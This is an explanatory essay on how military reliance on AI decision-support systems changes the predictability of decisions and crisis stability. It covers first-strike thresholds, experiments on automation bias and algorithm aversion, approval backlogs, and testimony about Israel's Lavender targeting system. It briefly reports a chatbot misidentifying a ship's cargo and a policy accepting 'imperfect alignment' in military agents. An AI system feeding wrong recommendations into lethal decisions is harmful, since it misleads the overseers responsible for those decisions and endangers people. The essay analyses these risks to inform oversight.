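# How Reliance on Computers and AI Changes the Predictability of Military Decisions

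## What predictability, machine dependence and crisis stability mean

Armed forces use computers to watch for missile launches, tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, rank targets, summarise intelligence and draft plans. Many of these programs are decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend or rank actions but leave the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a largely American sample of such products and found them marketed for seeing what is happening, planning a response and predicting what comes next. Many products did all three. Some of the newer ones use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents.

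A machine that always gives the same advice in the same circumstances can make its users easier to predict by leading them to act alike, but it can also make them harder to predict, because people respond to the advice differently. Some accept it with too little checking (automation bias), some reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a colleague (algorithm aversion), and some work around it. Suppose that nearly all of ten watch officers would hold fire at a certain kind of ambiguous radar track, and they are then given a machine that always recommends firing at such tracks. If half of them follow it and half do not, their commander, who could once predict almost any officer's decision, can now do no better than a coin toss. If all ten follow it, the commander can predict them perfectly, but they all fire, which may be wrong or dangerous.

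### Predictable to whom

Predictability is how well a particular observer can forecast what a person or organisation will do. The term means little without a specified observer, because different observers know different things.

The same change can make military decisions easier for one observer to predict and harder for another, because observers have different information. A commander predicting what subordinates will do knows their training and orders, and can often look at the same screen. A government is further removed from its forces, and has to predict what thousands of people, using several different tools, will report upwards and do on delegated authority. An opponent has to predict both the government and its forces, usually without seeing what the machines recommended or knowing how their users were told to treat the recommendations. If a staff accepts every recommendation, a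 superior who sees the recommendations can easily predict its decisions, but an opponent who has spent years studying how its officers think may find them harder to predict. An opponent who had obtained a copy of the software would find them easier to predict than before.

Governments were hard to predict long before they had AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a decision made quickly in a crisis may depend on who is present, whether a particular study is finished, and how someone with delegated authority chooses to use it. He also argued that some uncertainty can deter, because a state that fears a crisis may slip out of both sides' control has a reason to back away from it. But the uncertainty has to come from how events might unfold. If an opponent suspects that a government would rather not fight, vagueness about what that government will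 choose looks like a bluff.

### Reliance, dependence and the person's place

Reliance means acting on a machine's output in a particular decision. Machine dependence means that a person or force can no longer do a task acceptably without the machine. An officer may rely on a route planner every day and still read a map well enough to manage when the planner fails.

A US Army case shows how reliance could turn into dependence. A task force working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports the task force leader's claim, made in November 2026, that the agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Using the agent this way is reliance, and dependence would begin if the unit gave the spare 85 hours to other work, let the old method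 lapse, and then lost the agent. Only taking the agent away would reveal the dependence, so a commander who has never tried this may not know whether the unit has become dependent.

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing, whether from overload, doubt or a broken radio link, because the machine stays idle in the first and goes ahead in the second. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts that the United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. That commitment requires a person's approval but does not address how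 much that person knows beyond what a machine has shown.

### Why the fear of attack can cause one

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. The idea owes most to Schelling's 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which describes a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be reasoning the same way.

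A simple rule captures the pressure on one side. Let L1 be what a side loses if it strikes first and L2 what it loses if the other side does. Waiting costs nothing when no attack comes. The side puts the chance of an attack at p. If it strikes, it loses L1 for certain. If it waits, it loses L2 with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages p × L2. Striking is the cheaper course when

p × L2 > L1, or in other words when p > L1/L2.

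If striking first would bring a loss of 60 (L1) and being struck first a loss of 100 (L2), the side strikes once it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If L1 is as large as L2, the side does not strike first however much it fears an attack, since p cannot exceed 1. Ellsberg (1960) worked out a more general form of this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, for a Soviet leadership weighing an attack on the United States, and named it the "critical risk". He wanted American planners to raise it. Missiles on submarines would do so, because a Soviet first strike could not destroy them and would still bring retaliation.

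His contrary example was missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviets struck first (L1). But they would add a great deal to Soviet losses if the Americans struck first (L2), so the Soviet threshold would fall. Soviet planners would also see that an American first strike had become more attractive, and their p would rise. Missiles bought for deterrence could therefore make an attack more likely.

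Schelling found that two players' fears of surprise attack do not feed on each other without limit if both players are calculating and know the odds. In his worked example, a player scores 1 for no war, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack together and −0.5 for falling victim to surprise. Each player also has some known chance of attacking by accident or out of irrationality. When that chance is 20% for both, waiting scores 0.64 on average and striking 0.4, so both wait. At 80%, waiting scores 0.04 and striking 0.1, so both strike. The players do not move from waiting to striking through a gradual spiral of fear. If the known risk is too small to justify a strike, neither has reason to worry that the other will strike out of fear.

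The spiral returns when each side depends on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid of surprise will usually accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to launch an attack by mistake. The other side sees that its danger has grown and loosens its own criteria for treating a warning as real. Both end up less safe than if they had agreed on less sensitive settings. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement, because the settings depend largely on how long people will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency. An opponent cannot inspect these the way it can count radars, so the difficulty of predicting another state's decisions directly increases instability.

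The L1/L2 rule leaves out a lot. Ellsberg warned that American estimates of Soviet gains and losses might be badly wrong or out of date, and that Soviet behaviour might be impulsive, poorly coordinated or the work of subordinates acting without authority. The rule also allows only a choice between striking and waiting, when a government in a crisis can put forces on alert, disperse them, call the other government or wait ten more minutes for data from a second sensor. It takes p as given, although p depends partly on what the other side believes. It also assumes that both sides prefer peace. A state that expects to come out ahead by attacking has a negative L1, and no reassurance about p will hold it back. The rule is most useful for asking which of its terms a new machine would change, and in which direction.

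### What machines do to the terms

Warning and intelligence software changes p, what a side believes about the other. Better sensors and faster analysis could calm a leader who would otherwise assume the worst. They can also produce a convincing false belief. In 2026, for example, US personnel prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, which relays CNN's reporting. No amount of data will bring p to 0 or 1 while the other side is still undecided. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin, where the next result remains unpredictable even after a thousand tosses have established that the coin is fair.

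Machines also change L1 and L2. The *Texas National Security Review* essay describes how drones, seabed sensors and software that merges their data might track mobile missile launchers and submarines, the forces that a nuclear state counts on to survive an attack. A state whose forces can be tracked would lose more by waiting to be hit. If its L1 is 40 and its L2 rises from 50 to 100, its threshold drops from 80% to 40%, and it may strike on a suspicion it would not have acted on before. The state doing the tracking would face less retaliation if it struck first, so its L1 and its threshold also fall.

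The essay qualifies its argument by noting that AI has entered nuclear forces too recently for anyone to measure its effect, and that leaders have strong reasons to keep control of escalation themselves. It expects states confident that they can retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and insecure states to take more. This is plausible, and unwelcome if true, because insecure states already have low thresholds.

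According to a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, decision-makers who use AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy take on a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail. Bad information from an ill-suited or insecure system can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts widen or worsen a conflict although nobody intended that effect. Leaders who discover that someone has tampered with a system may no longer know whether their forces would work or survive, and may choose to escalate on purpose if they think war is close.

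### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

The public record is fullest for the United States, where the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "AI-first" force and set up seven leading projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

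Two of his instructions bear on predictability and dependence. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, which leaves commanders little time to learn how one model behaves before the next arrives. He also ordered a funding review for exercises that do not meaningfully include AI. This gives units a reason to practise with AI and less reason to practise without it, though only practice without AI would show whether they could still cope on their own.

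Use of GenAI.mil, the Department of War's platform for commercial AI tools, has spread quickly. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok followed (Fortune, 2026). More than 1.6 million people had used it within six months (Department of War, 2026), and by September it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). In his memorandum, Hegseth had set out to reach three million military and civilian personnel.

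Those are counts of people who use a set of office tools. The platform is meant to reduce drudge work, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The total includes, for example, a contracting officer who drafts paperwork with a chatbot, which doesn't affect any decision to fire. The counts establish that some kind of reliance has become ordinary, but they cannot show how many combat decisions rely on a machine or how many units have become dependent on one.

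Supervision of military AI has not kept up with the Pentagon's ambitions. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the division charged with responsible military AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

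The public evidence on China and other states is older and thinner. Probasco and colleagues cite a call by the Chinese army for software to support command decisions at battalion and company level, and a Chinese company's system for guiding commanders with real-time intelligence. Japan had set 2027 as its target for speeding up decisions with AI. The same collection includes a Russian statement about "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in the future, and an Australian statement that high-level strategic advice was beyond the AI of its day. All of this evidence dates from 2024 or before and consists of requests, advertisements and hopes. It shows that several armed forces wanted such systems, but not how many Chinese or Russian officers act on a machine's advice in late 2026. Foreign planners can read in Hegseth's memorandum how the United States intends to fight with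 AI, but American planners have no comparable public document for China, so they must guess how much China relies on machines when they forecast its behavior.

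## How a person responds to a machine's recommendation

A commander who knows how many people use a system still cannot predict how one officer will respond to its recommendation. The officer may follow it or override it, and either choice may be a mistake. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly in civilian work such as flying and medicine. Experiments on military tasks are fewer and more recent, and their results seem at first to conflict.

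Automation bias, the habit of checking a machine too little, leads to two kinds of error. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, as when an operator treats an airliner as hostile because the screen labels it so. An operator who misses an approaching missile because no alarm sounded commits an error of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) traces automation bias to people handing over mental work to machines. These people watch both the machine and the task less closely than the machine's accuracy justifies. Some believe the machine has abilities that its designers never gave it, and in bad cases they follow it against the evidence in front of them.

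A machine's good record can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense because checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely turns up a mistake.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) lists several causes of algorithm aversion identified in earlier research. People distrust a machine they know has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Those who are confident in their own ability may unfairly reject a machine's advice, and people generally become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

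Automation bias gets more attention from governments and scholars than the rejection of good advice from a machine, perhaps because rejecting advice often looks like a failure to act, and people blame a harmful failure to act less than a harmful act. Both mistakes can kill. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Horowitz and Kahn attribute three deaths in 2003 partly to misplaced reliance on the automated Patriot missile system.

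### Two rates instead of one

The same operator can follow a wrong recommendation and reject a correct one in a single shift, so a single level of "trust" does not describe reliance well. Describing it requires both the rate at which the operator follows the machine when it is right and the rate at which the operator follows it when it is wrong.

Suppose that an operator has to label each aircraft friendly or hostile, with help from a machine that is right 90% of the time. The operator accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 30% of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 aircraft, this happens:

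| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (900) | 855 correct | 45 mistaken |
| Machine wrong (100) | 70 mistaken | 30 correct |

With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The pair therefore gets 855 + 30 = 885 aircraft right, or 88.5%. This is 15 fewer than the 900 the machine would get right alone, because the operator corrects 30 of its errors but adds 45 new ones.

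Call the machine's accuracy m, the rate of following right advice a, and the rate of following wrong advice b. The pair's accuracy is

m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − b),

and the operator improves on the machine only when

(1 − b)/(1 − a) > m/(1 − m).

If a machine is right 90% of the time, an operator raises accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The operator in the example is only six times as likely (30% against 5%), and so lowers accuracy. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed four, and the same operator would raise accuracy from 80% to 82%. An operator who keeps rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates can therefore start to lower accuracy because the machine has improved.

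This sum treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a commander would not do. If the 30 errors the operator caught were airliners marked as hostile, and the 45 new errors were missed drones that fell in an empty field, the lower score might be worth accepting. The formula also needs changing when there are more than two options, because an operator who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

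An operator's acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well they judge recommendations. The operator in the example accepts 925 recommendations out of 1,000. A second operator who accepts 92.5% of recommendations regardless of their merit would have the same acceptance rate in the log, but that operator and the machine together would be right only 84% of the time.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

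In a preregistered study, Horowitz and Kahn gave a task of this kind to about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing-tip shape, and practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features partly or wholly hidden. In some rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. In the others, they received advice after answering, from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive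 testing and training" or as still undergoing them. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How they responded to the algorithm depended partly on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They think novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed know when to check it.

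Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched on an algorithm's advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People followed a human adviser more often than an algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was still in testing. They may have assumed that an algorithm would do better than a human analyst if both were only half trained.

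Most of these figures measure how often people switched answers, which is not the same as bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to a well-tested adviser. The 23% also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was no reason to switch. A more useful measure is the share of switches that were improvements. Among people with poor practice scores who switched on an algorithm's advice, that share was around half for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most. The higher share suggests better judgement, whereas a lower rate of switching could just be stubbornness.

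### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it for a tiny bonus on their course marks. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure mistakes, Kahn and colleagues counted only trials in which the advice came from the algorithm, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are small partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background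 in AI. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 mistakes, and its margin of error ranges from 4.4% to 12.1%.

The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. There is reason to doubt that conclusion, because only about half the advice was correct, so the figures would mean that both groups rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations.

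The likely explanation is which rounds the paper counted. It describes them as rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 1,592 of them for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with an algorithm (45% of the public's 7,020 rounds had one, and half of those, about 1,580, were easier). If the count includes rounds in which the person and the algorithm agreed from the start, many of the people recorded as rejecting right advice had already given the right answer. The cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice would remain after a correction and would probably grow, because the public's first answer was wrong more often, so wrong advice more often matched what they already thought.

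Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but about as often for an algorithm as for a human (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither the testing nor the type of adviser made much difference to the young members of the public. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, so the comparisons are safer to use than the rates themselves.

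### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Labelling pictures of aircraft is very different from deciding whether to bomb a building. *Black Box Warfare*, which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, studied a task closer to that decision. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

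*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either an AI system or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve strikes based on the officers' information, especially when collateral damage would be high, but more detailed information eliminated the gap. The study found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, although many legal and ethical scholars had assumed that people would rubber-stamp an AI's targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), credits "explainable AI" features, which give users some explanation of a recommendation, with reducing aversion to the AI and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation.

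This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because people treated a machine's information worse than a person's. But people who prefer human sources can still trust machines too much. Suppose soldiers approve 80% of the unsound strikes an officer proposes and 70% of those a machine proposes. They are averse to the machine, but they still approve most of its unsound strikes. Shereshevsky warns that his finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

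### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn mainly counted changed answers, Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes, and the Israeli experiments compared approval of recommendations from human and machine sources. The same soldier could change few answers, make few mistakes and still prefer a human source, which would fit all three studies.

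Stakes probably explain part of the remaining difference. The Israeli participants became more reluctant to act on the machine's information as the expected harm grew, while the aircraft task had no real equivalent. Even when stakes are high, aversion isn't always safe, because its effect on a crisis depends on what the machine has recommended. A soldier who distrusts a machine's proposed strike can decline it without causing any deaths, but an air-defence operator who distrusts a machine's report that an aircraft is friendly may shoot it down.

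The evidence that experience with AI explains why the cadets switched less than the young public is mixed. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the young public. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, switching peaks at a little over 0.2 and falls at higher scores, so the cadets should have switched less, and they did. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed wrong advice alone, they found no detectable effect of AI background after controlling for which group a person belonged to. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because they tested only for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curved one.

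The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the young members of the public. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less need of a machine, but practice scores had no detectable effect in the same analysis either. This skill may matter less in targeting anyway. A soldier can compare a wing tip with a guide, but cannot tell from a name in a file whether the man is a fighter, and so has to depend more on who supplied the file.

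Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public, but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they were trained. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. A fair test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI and compare them with the rest.

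Military training in general cannot fully explain the cadets' responses, because the Israeli participants had also served and they preferred human sources. One difference is that the cadets always learned how well tested their adviser was. Among the Israelis, too, the preference for human sources disappeared when they had more information. Perhaps soldiers prefer people by default when they have little else to judge by. None of the experiments tested this directly, but it would explain why the cadets responded to testing and not to whether the adviser was human.

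All this evidence comes from surveys, which is the hardest objection to answer. Even the Israeli project, which had a realistic interface, was an experimental survey with simulated scenarios, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Early press reports said that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender within seconds, which would suggest far more deference than the surveys found, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

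Surveys may be especially unlikely to produce automation bias. The cadets typically finished theirs in 12 minutes and saw at most ten recommendations, about half of which were wrong. An operator who has watched a system get everything right for six months is in a very different position, the one in which Lyell and Coiera found the most errors. The aircraft tests could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice something the machine missed, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

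Survey participants also faced no blame for their decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre sets out a pessimistic argument that the more soldiers can blame their technological aides when things go wrong, the less care they will take to prevent it. It also raises the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern about "moral deskilling", in which people lose the capacity for moral judgement because machines relieve them of using it. The Australian forces have a practical reason to find out whether the pessimists are right, as they are already bringing human–machine teams into their operations, according to Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. If this argument is right, surveys will underestimate automation bias, because participants who face no blame gain nothing by having a machine to blame. But surveys could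 also overestimate it, because an officer who expects an inquiry may prefer a colleague's advice to a program's on the grounds that it is easier to defend.

### Whether training and explanations improve judgement

An army can get its people to accept more of a machine's advice without improving their judgement. The operator in the worked example accepts 95% of the machine's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If the machine starts giving explanations for its answers, and the operator then accepts 98% of the right ones but only 60% of the wrong ones, the pair is right 92.2% of the time and now does better than the machine alone. If the explanations are merely persuasive, and the operator accepts 98% of all answers, right or wrong, acceptance rises further but the pair is right only 88.4% of the time, slightly less than without explanations.

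The gap in the Israeli experiments could have closed for either of two reasons. Participants may have used the extra detail to recognise sound targets, as the abstract's mention of thoughtful evaluation suggests, or the detail may have impressed them. Researchers can distinguish the two by including some targets that a careful reader could see were unsound. If the explanations improve judgement, people should reject more of these targets and approve more of the sound ones.

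An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether it gives the operator anything to check. If a system attributes an intercepted call to the wrong man and then displays the call as its reason for recommending him, the explanation will look convincing because it repeats the mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI.

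The aircraft tests happened to include one such design. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had already looked at the aircraft and formed a view. Many real systems show the recommendation first, so the tests may have found less automation bias than the same people would show at work. Armed forces could copy the procedure, but it takes time, and they often buy these systems to save time.

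The West Point results are more informative about training because they include wrong advice. Cadets rejected about the same share of right advice as the public did, but followed wrong advice less than half as often. If they had just been more stubborn, they would also have rejected more right advice. Whatever made the cadets different seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad. Removing rounds in which person and algorithm already agreed would probably improve the cadets' record on right advice too, since fewer of their first answers needed correcting.

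A course that taught operators only to be suspicious of the machine could do harm. If the operator in the example became warier and accepted 85% of the machine's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, the pair would catch 20 more errors per 1,000 aircraft but reject 90 more right answers, and their accuracy would fall to 81.5%. Training also can't do much if orders work against it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with the senior officers who wrote them.

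### What a commander can forecast about an operator

In the worked example, the operator accepts 95% of the machine's right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. A commander who sees the recommendation and always predicts that the operator will accept it will be right 92.5% of the time. But these predictions fail six times as often when the machine is wrong, which is when they matter most, and the commander usually won't know at the time whether it is wrong.

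Personnel records would not help a commander much in predicting who will follow a machine's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues' analysis of who did so included cadet status, age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Together these factors gave a pseudo-R² of 0.024, a measure of fit on which zero means that they predict no better than the average rate does. Cadets were less likely to make this mistake, but a commander could hardly predict which cadet would make it, or when.

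Some changes in behaviour are easier to foresee, at least in direction. Operators will probably rely on a machine more as the task gets harder, and less if they are confident in their own skill. Those trained like the cadets will follow it more readily if they hear that it has passed extensive tests. If civilians are likely to die, operators will probably hesitate longer over a strike proposed by a machine than over one proposed by an officer, unless the machine supplies supporting detail.

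To forecast what a particular operator will do, a commander has to measure both rates by slipping known errors into exercises and recording which ones the operator accepts. This takes a lot of errors, because if an operator accepts 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 50% to 85%. The result also applies only to the machine the operator used, and at the pace Hegseth has ordered, the unit may soon have a different one.

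Nobody gets hurt in exercises or surveys, which limits what they can show about combat. If the Israeli findings carry over to combat, a commander who has tested an operator on low-risk targets will overestimate how readily that operator will approve a machine's proposal to bomb an occupied building. But if months of accurate advice have made the operator less likely to check the machine's proposals, the commander will underestimate how readily the operator will approve. No experiment has yet tested both effects on the same person, so a commander cannot tell in advance which would be stronger.

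## How pace and volume change human approval

A commander who tests how often an operator follows right and wrong advice learns those rates only for the pace of the test. In the aircraft tests, people had only seconds to look at each aircraft, but the next one never arrived before they had dealt with the last. In a war, a machine may produce recommendations faster than its users can examine them, and an operator may behave quite differently with forty cases waiting than with one.

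### How a backlog forms

Suppose that one officer reviews a machine's recommendations. Each review takes five minutes on average, so the officer can do 12 an hour. Recommendations arrive at random, averaging 10 an hour. The officer has time for all of them and is even idle for ten minutes in the hour, but the average recommendation still takes 30 minutes from arrival to decision. Arrivals come in clusters, some reviews run long, and the officer cannot use a quiet spell to work ahead on cases that don't exist yet. The standard queueing model gives the average time, in hours, as

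1/(review rate − arrival rate),

which is 1/(12 − 10), or half an hour. The delay rises steeply as the arrival rate approaches the review rate:

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| More than 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

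A 15% rise in arrivals, from 10 to 11.5 an hour, makes the delay four times as long. With 20 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by eight every hour, and a 12-hour shift that started with an empty queue ends with about 96 cases waiting. In the model, review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly five minutes, the delay would still rise sharply near the limit, from about 18 minutes at 10 arrivals an hour to about an hour at 11.5. A commander who has only seen a unit on ordinary days could easily miss how close it is to that limit.

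Faster machines also make the approving officer look slow. In US Army exercises in 2020, according to Breaking Defense (2021), AI found possible targets in satellite images and got the data to artillery batteries in tens of seconds instead of the usual tens of minutes. A person still approved each order. If a five-minute approval follows 20 minutes of other work, it takes up a fifth of the total time. If the other work is cut to 20 seconds, the same approval takes up 94%. The officer works as fast as before, but almost any further time saved has to come from shortening the review.

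With a human in the loop, a recommendation may be out of date by the time someone approves it. A truck detected two hours ago may have left, and a bus may have parked in its place. With a human on the loop, if 20 recommendations arrive each hour and the supervisor can review only 12, eight actions an hour go ahead without review. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that this kind of oversight collapses under realistic conditions. On volume alone, these figures support that claim, unless the supervisor can pick out the few cases that need attention.

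### How officers clear a backlog

An officer who can't keep up has to shorten each review, group cases together or pass them on. To hold the average delay at half an hour when 20 cases arrive each hour, the officer would have to spend under three minutes on each. If 100 cases arrived each hour, the officer would have 35 seconds for each.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think officers who fall behind will improvise in ways stranger than hurrying. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), they dispute the assumption that people working with AI will always outperform either people or AI alone. They argue that in intense fighting, late decisions rest on outdated information and cause further delays elsewhere. Officers improvise because they are uncomfortable with the gap between what they are supposed to do and what they are doing, everyone they could ask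 for help is swamped too, and military culture discourages giving up.

The title comes from a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. When they can't keep up, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, hats and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up further. A military superior who looks only at how many cases a unit has cleared could make the same mistake.

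Hill and Gerras expect three improvisations in particular, one of which is bundling, where an officer approves a group of recommendations all at once. The officer may know the group's purpose but not its contents. If a machine is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, about seven in eight batches of 20 will contain at least one error. Bundling turns a human in the loop into something closer to a human on the loop, while the rules and paperwork stay the same. Superiors who expect a judgement on each case won't foresee what a unit does when its officers judge batches, especially if each officer groups cases differently.

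Officers may also accept the machine's recommendations without the checks that procedure requires. Superiors can easily predict what an officer who approves everything will do, but they also need to know when a careful officer will stop checking, which depends on how many cases are waiting that day.

The third improvisation is changing the system's settings without permission. An officer might lower the priority of some decisions, extend the time allowed for them, cut the information on the screen or let the machine handle more cases by itself. Two neighbouring units that supposedly run the same system could then respond differently to the same radar track, and their commander would not know why. Hill and Gerras expect such changes to become routine because they solve the immediate problem. The damage may appear later and in another unit, a risk they connect to the theory of "normal accidents",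 in which small errors spread through tightly connected systems.

This is all a forecast. The essay presents no experiment in which officers faced a growing queue, and its only military evidence that officers cut corners is a few quotations from Israeli personnel in Gaza.

### The testimony about Lavender

Those quotations come from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza. By their account, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that it had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use for lower-ranking suspects.

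One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He was confirming that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks, and he described himself as no more than "a stamp of approval". This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but however long it takes, it can't catch a man marked because he now has a militant's old phone.

The 90% figure was also unreliable once the threshold changed. The same officer said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so the error rate probably rises, but a sample checked at the old threshold can't be used to measure the increase.

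Hill and Gerras use the 20-second check as an example of excessive deference, but +972 Magazine's sources describe it as the protocol, adopted with the army's approval. If the sources are right, the officers' superiors could predict the behaviour because they had asked for it, but an ally or a court relying on the army's published rules would have been surprised.

The figures in the testimony suggest that the officer could have spent longer on each target. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. At five minutes each they would take five hours, which still fits into a shift. A full investigation of each person would have taken far longer. The army had carried one out before killing someone this way in earlier wars, when it was targeting a few dozen senior commanders. The sources said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing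 a target regardless of rank, and turned to automation because its staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people.

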